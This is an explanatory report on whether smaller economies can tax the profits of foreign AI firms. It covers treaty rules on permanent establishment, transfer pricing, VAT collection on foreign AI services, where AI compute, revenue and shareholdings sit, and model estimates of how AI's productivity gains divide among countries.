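# Who gains from AI across countries, and whether smaller economies can tax the firms that earn the profits

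## How AI income crosses borders and who may tax it

The international taxation of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns which governments may tax the income that firms earn by selling AI systems across borders. Most of the largest AI firms are American or Chinese, but their customers are nearly everywhere. A common argument says that smaller economies, meaning all except the United States and China, mostly can't tax the foreign firms that supply them. The argument has four premises. Profits from AI concentrate in a few firms in a few places. Present rules give the countries where customers live little right to tax those profits. A country that tries alone may drive away investment or face American tariffs. International agreements have not closed the gap in taxing rights. Any of these premises could be false, or true but less important than it sounds, and much depends on what "gains from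 AI" means.

### Four kinds of gain

A firm's profit goes to its owners, and for tax purposes it is located in whichever country the firm books it. Part of any profit is the normal return that investors need before they will put up money. The rest is rent, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as unusually high returns tied to scarcity or market power. AI rent is therefore profit from AI above the normal return, which a firm earns because rivals cannot easily match its product. According to the paper, some AI firms can be expected to earn rent because the most advanced models need computing power, energy, water, data and talent on a scale that smaller competitors can't readily assemble.

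Wages and supplier income go to the people and companies that do the work, and they can be much larger than profit. OpenAI, the American firm behind ChatGPT, spent $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, according to leaked accounts reported by The Deep Dive (2026). It paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion for cloud computing, research support and related services. TechCentral.ie puts OpenAI's operating loss at $8 billion, excluding share-based pay and a large accounting charge. OpenAI therefore had no profit to tax, even though customers around the world paid it billions of dollars and its suppliers had plenty of income.

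Users gain as well. Suppose a translator pays $240 a year for a chatbot but would have paid up to $1,000. The $760 difference is consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its buyer minus what the buyer pays. If the translator also gets more work done in a day, productivity rises too. For people who use AI to earn a living, these two gains overlap, since the extra output is much of the reason they pay. Neither gain appears in the AI firm's accounts.

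Tax revenue differs from the other gains because governments take it out of profits, wages and spending. Which country collects it depends partly on where these occur and partly on law.

The wages, tax revenue, time savings and profit from a ChatGPT subscription in Munich can be spread across several countries. An Irish subsidiary of OpenAI has provided the service to users in the European Union since 15 February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. Part of the subscription supports wages in Dublin, where OpenAI has more than 120 employees and has announced at least 450 jobs, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*. Another part pays for Microsoft's servers. Germany is entitled to the value added tax, and the subscriber in Munich benefits from the hours saved. OpenAI will probably report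 any eventual profit in the United States.

In Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits*, Mona Sloane and Ekkehard Ernst argue that this ease of trade makes it hard for a national government to ensure that consumers, producers, public agencies and workers all benefit fairly. That seems right, but they do not measure how the gains are divided.

### Home country and market country

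Two countries can have a claim on the same profit. The home country claims it because the firm has its headquarters and is tax resident there. The market country, where the customers or users are, claims some of it because the sales happened there. If both taxed the whole amount, much cross-border business would not be worthwhile, so countries sign tax treaties that divide the right to tax.

The campaign group Human Rights Watch traces the usual dividing rule to the 1920s and finds it in thousands of bilateral treaties. Many of them follow a model text that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, maintains. The OECD's commentary on Article 7 of that model sets out the rule in two steps:

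1. Unless the foreign firm has a permanent establishment in the market country, that country may not tax its business profits.
2. If the firm does have one, the country may tax only the profits attributable to it.

The OECD generally defines a permanent establishment as a fixed place of business, such as an office or a factory. Having customers in a country is not enough, however many there are. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh, more than a third of the population, but according to Human Rights Watch it has no office there.

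Under the OECD's *Article 5*, a foreign firm also does not acquire a permanent establishment merely by selling through an independent agent acting in the ordinary course of business, or by owning a local subsidiary. Like any other local company, the subsidiary pays tax on its own profit, not its parent's.

This wording has not changed since AI arrived. *The 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (OECD, 2025) changed the text of only one article, which deals with disputes, and added commentary on when an employee's home can count as a firm's place of business. The new commentary is relevant to an AI company with one engineer working from home in Lisbon, but it does not change the position of a company with a million subscribers there and no staff.

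The rule has gaps because a treaty binds only the countries that signed it. Kenya, for example, has no tax treaty with the United States, so only Kenyan law determines what Kenya may claim from an American firm. But Human Rights Watch reports that countries which opt out of restrictive treaties typically gain only modest sums, because a government acting alone struggles with enforcement. The government can seize little from a firm that has no office or bank account in the country.

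Human Rights Watch cites a 2025 analysis of six American technology giants, which earned nearly half of their revenue outside the United States between 2015 and 2024 but booked only 30% of their estimated taxes to foreign governments. This suggests that other countries collect less than their share, though the shortfall is smaller than it looks because these firms do much of their research and engineering in the United States, and some of the profit plainly belongs there. But tax havens received a disproportionate part of that 30%, so the countries with the customers got less than the figure implies.

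### How a group divides its own profit

A multinational is usually dozens of companies that buy from and sell to one another. The prices they charge each other, called transfer prices, determine how much profit the group reports in each country. The group must generally use the prices that unrelated companies would have agreed on. This is hard to check for a unique AI model because no unrelated company sells the same thing.

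The subsidiary OpenAI Ireland had an average of 17 employees in 2024, according to its *Abridged Financial Statements* for that year. Its parent pays it on a cost-plus basis, covering its costs and adding a margin. It acts as an agent in customer contracts, so it does not count the full price of a subscription as its own revenue. At the end of 2024, it owed €27.0 million in value added tax and had accumulated €0.44 million in profit since its incorporation in March 2023.

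More subscribers would raise the tax collected on sales but barely change the Irish profit, which depends on what the Dublin office costs to run. This is not necessarily improper, since the seventeen people in Dublin did not build ChatGPT and OpenAI as a whole was losing money. But because the Dublin office is paid its costs plus a markup, Ireland would have the same small profit to tax even if the group were enormously profitable.

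Licence fees can have a similar effect. Suppose a local subsidiary sells in its own name, takes $100 million from customers and pays its parent $95 million for the right to offer the model. The subsidiary deducts the fee as a business cost and owes profit tax on $5 million at most. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a modelling paper, gives this deductible fee as a reason why ordinary company tax fails in a country that imports its AI. In the paper's model, the important factor is where firms book the rent, and moving the servers does not change what a tax at the customer's end collects. Booking profit in a low-tax country that hosted neither the activity nor the sales is usually called profit shifting, and it can reduce tax revenue in the home country as well as the market country.

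A market country can impose a withholding tax, which the payer deducts before sending the money abroad. At 10%, the subsidiary in the example would send its parent $85.5 million and pay $9.5 million to its own government. This works fairly well when the payer is a local business, but badly when it is an individual, such as a student paying by bank card, because governments do not want to make individuals collect tax. Treaties also often reduce the withholding rate or abolish the tax. A plain subscription may not count as a licence fee, in which case the rule about permanent establishments applies instead.

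### Why value added tax is different

Value added tax (VAT), which some countries call goods and services tax, is a tax on consumption. For cross-border trade, most countries follow the destination principle, which gives the tax to the country where the customer is. High-level officials from 104 jurisdictions and international organisations endorsed guidelines based on that principle in November 2015, according to the OECD. A country can therefore charge VAT on a foreign AI service sold to customers there, even if the supplier has no physical presence in the country.

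The OECD's *Mechanisms for the Effective Collection of VAT/GST* describes two ways to collect VAT or GST on sales by foreign suppliers. The supplier can register, add the tax to its price and send it to the tax authority, or the customer can account for the tax directly. Countries generally use the first method for sales to households and the second for sales to businesses.

Indonesia uses the supplier route. Its Directorate General of Taxes appoints overseas sellers as VAT collectors if they meet certain criteria, such as selling more than 600 million rupiah (less than $40,000) a year to Indonesian buyers. Appointed firms charge the tax and pay it to the government every month. The tax office appointed OpenAI in November 2025, the state news agency ANTARA reported. It removed OpenAI from the list in April 2026, calling this an administrative adjustment and giving no reason, according to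 VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*. It is unclear who, if anyone, has collected the tax on Indonesian ChatGPT subscriptions since.

The same round of changes added Perplexity, and two more AI firms, Kling AI and PLAUD, followed in May, as Zatnika (2026) reported in *DGT Appoints Two AI Companies as VAT Collectors for Electronic Commerce*. Receipts from all digital services under the scheme rose from 3.9 trillion rupiah in 2021 to 8.44 trillion (roughly half a billion dollars) in 2024, according to ANTARA. AI is presumably a small part of that. VietnamPlus reports that 232 of the 264 appointed firms had met their obligations by the end of April 2026. Other countries are still adopting similar rules, including Botswana, which issued its own on 29 May 2026 (KPMG).

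This revenue comes mostly from Indonesian households, not from the foreign firm's profit. The firm sends the tax to the government, but the customer usually pays a price that includes it. Economists therefore say that the incidence of VAT, meaning who ends up poorer because of it, falls mostly on the buyer. The firm loses only to the extent that it absorbs some of the tax or the higher price reduces its sales. Business customers can normally reclaim the VAT on what they buy, so sales to them ultimately raise little or no revenue.

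### A $1 billion example

In a hypothetical example, a country of 10 million people buys $1 billion of AI services a year before VAT, or $100 per resident, from one American firm. The firm has an assumed profit margin of 30%, which OpenAI did not have in 2025. It has no office, staff or agent in the country, and the country has an ordinary tax treaty with the United States.

Of the $1 billion, $700 million pays the firm's employees, cloud provider and other suppliers, who may all be outside the market country. The other $300 million is profit, which the United States taxes. *FDDEI*, a guide by the law firm Hone Maxwell, puts the federal rate on qualifying income from foreign customers at about 14% for tax years beginning after 2025, compared with an ordinary rate of 21%. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, describes qualifying income as simply export income taxed at a lower rate.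 If all the profit qualified, the US government would collect about $42 million.

The market country normally collects no profit tax, because the firm has no permanent establishment there. An ordinary 20% profit tax on the whole margin would yield $60 million, or $6 per resident.

| Item | Amount per year | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments, before VAT | $1 billion | Leaves the market country |
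| The firm's costs | $700 million | Wherever its staff and suppliers are |
| The firm's profit before tax | $300 million | United States |
| US tax at about 14% | About $42 million | US government |
| Profit tax in the market country | Nothing | Nowhere |
| VAT in the market country, at 15% | Up to $150 million | Market country's government, mostly at its own residents' expense |
| For comparison: a 20% profit tax on the whole margin | $60 million | Market country's government, if it had the right to tax |

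VAT revenue depends on who the customers are. At a rate of 15%, also invented, the government would receive $150 million if households bought everything, well over twice the missing profit tax. If the buyers were all businesses that reclaim their VAT, it would receive almost nothing.

The $60 million is roughly the most a 20% tax on profit would raise, and the actual amount could be far lower. Suppose the firm opened a sales subsidiary that cost $5 million a year to run, and paid it those costs plus 10%. The local profit would be $500,000 and the tax on it $100,000. So a local office would not be enough, and the country would also need a rule that assigned it more of the profit. Amount A, an OECD plan to let market countries tax a share of the largest firms' profits, is one attempt at such a rule. Digital services taxes avoid the problem because they are charged on revenue, and they apply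 whether or not the firm has a physical presence, as EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains.

Customers gain whatever the services are worth to them beyond the $1 billion they paid. If that surplus is $500 million, the country gains far more than the $60 million in tax it loses, but if the surplus is only $20 million, the lost tax is three times what customers gained.

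## Where the profits, computing power and ownership of AI are

In the $1 billion example, all of the supplier's profit went to the United States. Real AI profits also go mostly there, in line with the first premise of the argument, but the premise is wrong that China takes most of the rest. Chinese firms have capable models and many users but so far earn little from them. Taiwan and South Korea, which the premise leaves out, probably make more profit from AI than China does.

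A subscriber's payment passes through several firms. American AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The cloud companies fill their data centres with specialised chips, many of them from the American designer Nvidia, which pays other firms to manufacture the chips and supply the memory. Each firm can make a profit or a loss, and they are not all in the same country.

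### Computing power

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of where AI chips are. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and figures on Chinese production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. Other ways of counting give a similar American share but quite different Chinese ones.

| What Epoch AI counts | Date | United States | China |
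|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips ended up | Chips since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owns the chips | End of 2025 | 71% for five firms alone | Just over 5% |
| Where large AI clusters stand | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The 72% and 71% figures are similar by coincidence. The first covers all chips in the United States, whoever owns them, and the second covers chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle anywhere in the world. Other American companies also own chips, so the total American-owned share must be higher than 71%.

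China's 5% share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard high-end chip, by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power, and including it would raise the 5% to perhaps 7% or 8%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats the data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

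Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

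A computer's location is a poor guide to who profits from it. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* describes how the Chinese firms ByteDance and Alibaba use large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Nvidia made its profit when it sold the chips, and their owner now collects rent from the Chinese developer that uses them, while Malaysia provides the building and the electricity.

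*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, describes the "Compute North" as the countries with priority access to AI chips and legal authority over them, and the "Compute South" as those that have to rent. It takes the terms from a 2024 paper by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which sorted countries by the chips available in their public cloud data centres and called those with none "Compute Deserts". The classification helps show which governments could regulate the training of a model. It is less useful for tax, because a country can belong to the North because of data centres that American companies own.

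### Models and revenue

The United States and China together account for nearly all the computing power used to train leading models, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. China is close behind the United States in model quality. On tests of hacking skill, the Chinese GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download, performs as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chinese firms have also trained very large models despite restrictions on hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had trained one with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors.

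China's share of users depends heavily on which users you count. A study of website visits in 135 countries by the research organisation RAND, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, found that American models received 93% of visits in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models, the Chinese share rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Finnish asset manager Evli. Developers who use OpenRouter care more about price than most people do, so 48% surely overstates China's share of the whole market.

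Revenue is far more concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, and OpenAI at over $40 billion. It cites estimates of $175 billion to nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI industry, so two San Francisco firms take more than half. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese laboratories, was below $1 billion in the latest figures. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms combined is about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. That estimate includes indirect revenue from cloud services and advertising, which is presumably why it is higher than the laboratories' own sales would suggest.

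These annual rates are rough estimates, scaled up from a recent month or so. Anthropic also counts the full price when a customer buys through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). These uncertainties are far too small to close the gap with China.

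Chinese firms have many users but earn little because they charge much less and let anyone download many of their models for free. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that customers in China pay for AI video but hardly at all for text assistants, and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. DeepSeek, the best known of them, is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. So China supplies AI to the world, but for now its customers get most of the benefit through low prices. If Chinese firms raise their prices, or if their foreign sales keep growing, China will look more like the second great profit centre that the premise describes.

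### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Nvidia doesn't own a chip factory. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most leading-edge chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. TSMC's operating profit was about half its revenue in 2025. The insurer Allianz Trade estimates that AI-related goods make up 74% of Taiwan's exports, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

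South Korea's share comes from memory chips. The Korean company SK Hynix is the leading supplier of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and its operating margin in 2025 was close to TSMC's. This memory accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from 52% in early 2024. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, earned €9.6 billion after tax in 2025.

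These firms are the clearest counterexample to the premise, because they book large profits outside the United States and China, and their home governments can tax those profits without a new treaty. Their profits are smaller than the American firms' but not trivial. Nvidia's profit after tax was $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, while TSMC made about $55 billion in all of 2025.

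But they don't help the typical smaller economy much. TSMC and ASML owe their positions to decades of accumulated engineering, which a government in Nairobi or Lima can't create by policy alone. The United States is also trying to bring some of the work home. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, though forecasts still put the US share of leading-edge manufacturing at only around 28% by 2032. Some of the wages will move with the factories, and probably some of the taxable profit.

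### Data centres in the Gulf and Mistral in France

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the main examples of countries that hope to benefit from AI by hosting data centres. Both have energy, land and capital, and in Abu Dhabi the local firm G42 is building a very large data centre with Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Most of the money spent on servers goes to chip firms abroad. A country that supplies only the site therefore gets construction work, some electricity sales and a few permanent jobs.

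A country hosting a data centre gets more if its own companies own the building and the servers and rent them to a foreign laboratory. The rental profit then stays in the country, but so does any loss if demand is lower than expected or the chips become obsolete early. War adds to the risk in some regions. The 2026 conflict with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the supply of Qatari helium, which chipmakers need. The Gulf states are rich enough to bear such risks, but most countries hoping to attract data centres are not.

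France has a well-known AI developer, Mistral, which the Gulf mostly lacks. France can tax any profit Mistral makes in Paris under ordinary rules, but having a national AI company evidently doesn't guarantee much of a tax base. Mistral's revenue is below $1 billion a year according to You and Bye, less than a sixtieth of Anthropic's. Irwin and colleagues put it in the second rank of developers, along with G42. Some of its future profit would also leave France, since ASML bought about 11% of the company in 2025 and American investment funds own shares too.

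### Who owns the shares

After-tax profit belongs to shareholders, who can live anywhere. Other countries can therefore receive American AI profits by owning shares, even if they have no right to tax those profits.

Anthropic began trading in New York on 19 November 2026 with a market value of $1.5 trillion, in the biggest initial public offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June. Adding up market values by country would exaggerate the role of AI, because SpaceX also launches rockets and Microsoft was valuable long before ChatGPT. Private investment in AI is a better comparison. In 2024 it was $109 billion for American AI and $9.3 billion for Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures cited by the Council on Foreign Relations,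 though the Chinese state also spends heavily.

Norway is an example of how much a country can gain from owning shares. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil and gas income abroad, is worth around $2 trillion and owns on average about 1.5% of every listed company in the world. In mid-2025 the fund's largest shareholding was Nvidia, and it owned 1.35% of Microsoft. If the fund owns the same percentage of Nvidia, its share of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit is about $880 million, or nearly $160 for each Norwegian. By comparison, the 20% profit tax on a foreign AI supplier in the earlier example would have raised $6 per resident in a whole year.

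Norway doesn't receive all of this in cash. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the quarter, less than half of what it earned. The Norwegian government also limits its spending from the fund to roughly the expected real return, about 3% a year. But the money still belongs to Norway, which can get it without a trade dispute.

Foreigners held about $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024, nearly a fifth of the total, according to the US Treasury's annual survey. The largest holdings are in rich countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, and in fund centres such as Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, which hold shares for investors elsewhere. Pension funds in the rich countries spread the gains over millions of people. A country like Bangladesh has no comparable savings to invest.

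A poorer country could borrow or save to copy Norway, but it would be late, because share prices already reflect the profits investors expect. An investor who bought Nvidia in 2019 captured a large part of its later rent, but buying Anthropic at $1.5 trillion means paying for the expected rent in advance. The buyer can expect roughly a normal return unless the company does better than the market thinks. Buying shares at today's prices therefore won't transfer today's rents to a poorer country, though shares are a reasonable hedge if it fears losing its export industries to AI.

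### Whether these are rents yet

Most AI laboratories do not yet make a profit, let alone earn rent, but the firms that supply them are profitable. The table shows operating profit, the profit left after running costs and research but before interest and tax.

| Firm | Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
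| TSMC | 2025 | About $122 billion | About $62 billion | 51% |
| SK Hynix | 2025 | About $68 billion | About $33 billion | 49% |
| Amazon's cloud division | 2025 | About $129 billion | About $46 billion | 35% |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | –$0.7 billion | –4% |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | –$10.9 billion | –109% |

Nvidia's margin is hard to explain without economic rent. The company spends $9.2 billion a quarter on operating expenses, including research, and earns more than eight times that in operating profit. Customers would not pay such high prices if rivals could easily match its chips. Still, part of the profit is a fair reward for research that might have failed, and a high margin on sales isn't the same as a high return on capital.

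The cloud companies' profits are less certain. They earn good margins, but Epoch AI expected their spending on equipment to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. Accountants spread the cost of a server over several years. If the servers wear out or become obsolete sooner, the profits that cloud companies report today are too high.

Whether the AI laboratories look profitable depends on how one treats research. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on serving its customers, a gross margin of 39%, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report based on documents for shareholders. It also spent $8.6 billion on research and development, and its operating loss was $9.3 billion. Much of that research is really a running cost, because free Chinese models are perhaps half a year behind and OpenAI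 probably couldn't stop training new models and keep its customers for long. That makes it hard to agree with optimists who would count the research as an investment and call the underlying business profitable.

Anthropic is closer to making money. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into its shares, and the amount it had to record as owing grew as the shares rose in value. Before share-based pay and some charitable donations, it made $1.6 billion, and its operations brought in more cash than they used. On ordinary accounting, it still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion after nine months, according to the company-research site Sacra.

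Investors expect rents to come. To give its owners 5% a year on $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to earn $75 billion a year, more than its entire revenue at the July rate. Investors' money also pays for some of the profits further up the supply chain. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing in total. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed to $665 billion. When a laboratory pays these bills with money it has raised rather than revenue from sales, part of what looks like profit from AI users is a transfer from the laboratory's shareholders to Nvidia's.

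Competition could shrink margins at any layer, though the rent wouldn't necessarily disappear. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, which gives large buyers an alternative to Nvidia. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% last quarter to 71–72% in the next, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If more expensive memory is part of the reason, some of the rent is moving from Nvidia in California to memory makers in South Korea. If the laboratories' models are closely matched, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and users everywhere would gain. If one firm instead pulled well ahead, perhaps because its models sped up its own research, it could charge far more. Judging by who leads now, that firm would be American.

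A market country that won the right to tax its share of OpenAI's profit would collect nothing for now because OpenAI is making losses, and OpenAI could probably set those losses against later profits too. The firms with the large profits, Nvidia above all, sell mainly to other companies, and most of their chips end up in the United States. A rule that gave taxing rights to the countries where a firm's direct customers are would therefore leave the United States with the right to tax much of Nvidia's profit.

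### The PwC forecast

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the accounting and consulting firm PwC published *Sizing the Prize*, which estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to global GDP in 2030. PwC modelled the world economy with and without AI and assigned $7.0 trillion of the gain to China and $3.7 trillion to North America, together 68% of the total. This is the source of the claim, often made in articles about AI and inequality, that the United States and China will capture 70% of AI's gains by 2030. The North American figure, however, is not for the United States alone.

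PwC estimated where extra production would take place, and profit is only part of the value of that production. China came first largely because it has so much manufacturing to automate. Its factories would add to Chinese GDP whether they used Chinese software, American software or a free download. More than half of the $15.7 trillion came from consumers buying more and better products, and much of that spending would go to wages.

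Suppose a German carmaker pays an American laboratory $20 million a year for AI that saves it $100 million on imported parts. German GDP rises by $80 million and American GDP by at most $20 million, so Germany gets at least 80% of the extra GDP. Any profit the laboratory makes on the sale is American.

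## What other countries gain by using AI

If other AI customers do as well as the German carmaker, countries gain from AI wherever people use it, and the concentration of profits matters less than argued. The evidence supports this view fairly well for rich countries whose firms adopt AI quickly, but less well for poor countries. Countries that sell services such as call-centre work could end up worse off.

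### The OECD and Harvard model

Economists at the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab have published the most detailed country estimates. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, first work out how much more productive AI would make each industry over ten years. They multiply three numbers:

1. The gain on a single task. In experiments, AI made workers 14% more productive in customer service and 56% more productive in coding. The model uses 30%, the average of the three most precise results.
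2. The share of an industry's tasks that AI can speed up, which economists call exposure. Across whole economies, it runs from just over 30% to 60% in the central scenario.
3. The growth in adoption. Only regular use in a firm's core business counts, so the starting figures are low: about 7% of firms in Ireland, 4% in the average OECD country and 0.2% in Mexico. The central scenario assumes that AI spreads as fast as computers and the internet did, reaching around 40% of firms in the leading countries after ten years.

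If AI can speed up half of an industry's tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, over the decade. Countries differ far more in adoption than in the share of tasks AI can speed up. By 2034, adoption would reach 30–60% of firms in the United States, Ireland, Israel and South Korea, depending on the scenario, but only 2–10% in Mexico and Colombia.

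In the second stage, Filippucci and colleagues add trade by putting the industry gains into a model of the world economy with 76 countries and 45 industries in each. Industries that become more productive cut their prices, and firms and households everywhere change what they buy and from whom. The economists then increase the estimated gains by half to account for the extra investment that higher productivity usually brings.

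In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of income per person. After ten years, income per person would be about 1% higher than without AI in the country that gains least and nearly 10% higher in the country that gains most. Among the countries that gain most are the United States, Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which have large finance and professional service industries, and Israel, South Korea, Ireland and Sweden, where conditions for adoption are good. Mexico and Colombia are at the low end, and Indonesia and South Africa gain least among the large economies outside the OECD. If AI spreads only as fast as electricity did, the range falls to between 0.03 and 0.4 percentage points a year.

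Most of the countries at the top have no leading AI laboratory, which is good evidence for the rival view. They gain because their firms use AI in industries where it helps a lot. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even the countries with the smallest gains would add about 0.7 points a year to labour productivity instead of 0.1.

The estimated gains for China and India, home to about a third of the world's people, are much less certain because they depend on which adoption figures are right. The statistical method that fills gaps in the adoption data puts the share of Indian firms using AI at 0.04%, while several surveys suggest that adoption in both countries is about 50% higher than in the United States. The model's main results use the survey figures and show these two countries with some of the largest gains outside the OECD.

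### How AI gains cross borders through trade

A country can also gain from AI that foreign firms use. If American software companies become more productive, a Polish factory pays less for software. These cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and for more than half in some Latin American countries.

The same price cuts hurt local firms that compete with the foreign ones. A Polish software company that hasn't adopted AI must match the lower American price or lose customers. Exporters of finance and IT services are especially vulnerable, because AI affects their industries most. So are exporters of oil and metals, because their buyers can easily switch to suppliers in another country.

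Firms may also learn from foreign suppliers. A Mexican retailer that uses an American warehouse company, for example, might copy its AI system for managing stock. When Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI know-how spreads about as easily as patented inventions, this learning adds little to countries' gains. When they make the effect six times stronger, Mexico's gains triple and those of Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica rise by 40–90%. No data support the stronger effect, which they chose so that adoption in Latin America would grow about as fast as in the slowest EU countries.

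In another experiment, one country at a time uses no AI while every other country adopts it. The median OECD country gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3% after a decade, because lost sales cancel nearly all the benefit of cheaper imports. In Britain and Israel, the loss of competitiveness subtracts about 0.2 points a year. No real country will avoid AI completely, but the experiment suggests that a government can't rely on cheap imports from countries that use it.

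### The IMF's estimates for poorer regions

The OECD and Harvard results leave out nearly all of the poorest countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, includes them as a group. It assumes that AI raises American productivity by 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years. It scales this gain for other regions by their exposure to AI and by an index of preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

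The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years. The last column multiplies each region's gain by its size.

| Region | Share of world GDP | Extra GDP, low to high scenario | Share of the world's extra GDP, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 1.8–5.4% | 32% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 1.6–4.7% | 19% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 1.5–4.4% | 19% |
| China | 16.8% | 1.2–3.5% | 14% |
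| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 1.1–3.2% | 5% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, and Russia | 8.5% | 1.0–3.0% | 6% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 0.9–2.7% | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 0.7–2.2% | 3% |

The United States and China together get about 46% of the extra GDP, well below the 68% that PwC assigned to China and North America. Other countries get more than half, though most of that goes to rich ones. Low-income countries gain 2.7%, half the US percentage, and far less in money, since 2.7% is $27 for someone who lives on $1,000 a year.

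These figures assume that every country can get the technology. In another scenario, export restrictions and chip shortages halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in all emerging economies except China. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries.

### Evidence from Anthropic's usage data

Both models are forecasts, but *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) examines what people already do with AI. The IMF working paper uses five samples, each of about a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to one of a list of occupational tasks, such as modifying software or writing press releases. The last three samples also include the country each user was in.

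The first of Fan and Nguyen's two measures, the labour cost equivalent, puts a price on the time that AI saves. They multiply the hours saved by the local wage for that kind of work, then scale up from Claude to all AI chatbots. They get $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP in the 86 countries with full wage data. Other assumptions about Claude's market share and number of conversations give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

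This value is 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries. High-income countries account for 96% of the total.

The second measure, the AI concentration index, measures how concentrated the time savings are in well-paid occupations. It is zero if each occupation's share of the savings matches its share of employment, and it approaches 1 if all the savings go to the best-paid occupations. The index is 0.49 in the United States, where professionals are 23% of workers but account for 84% of the time saved. It is 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania.

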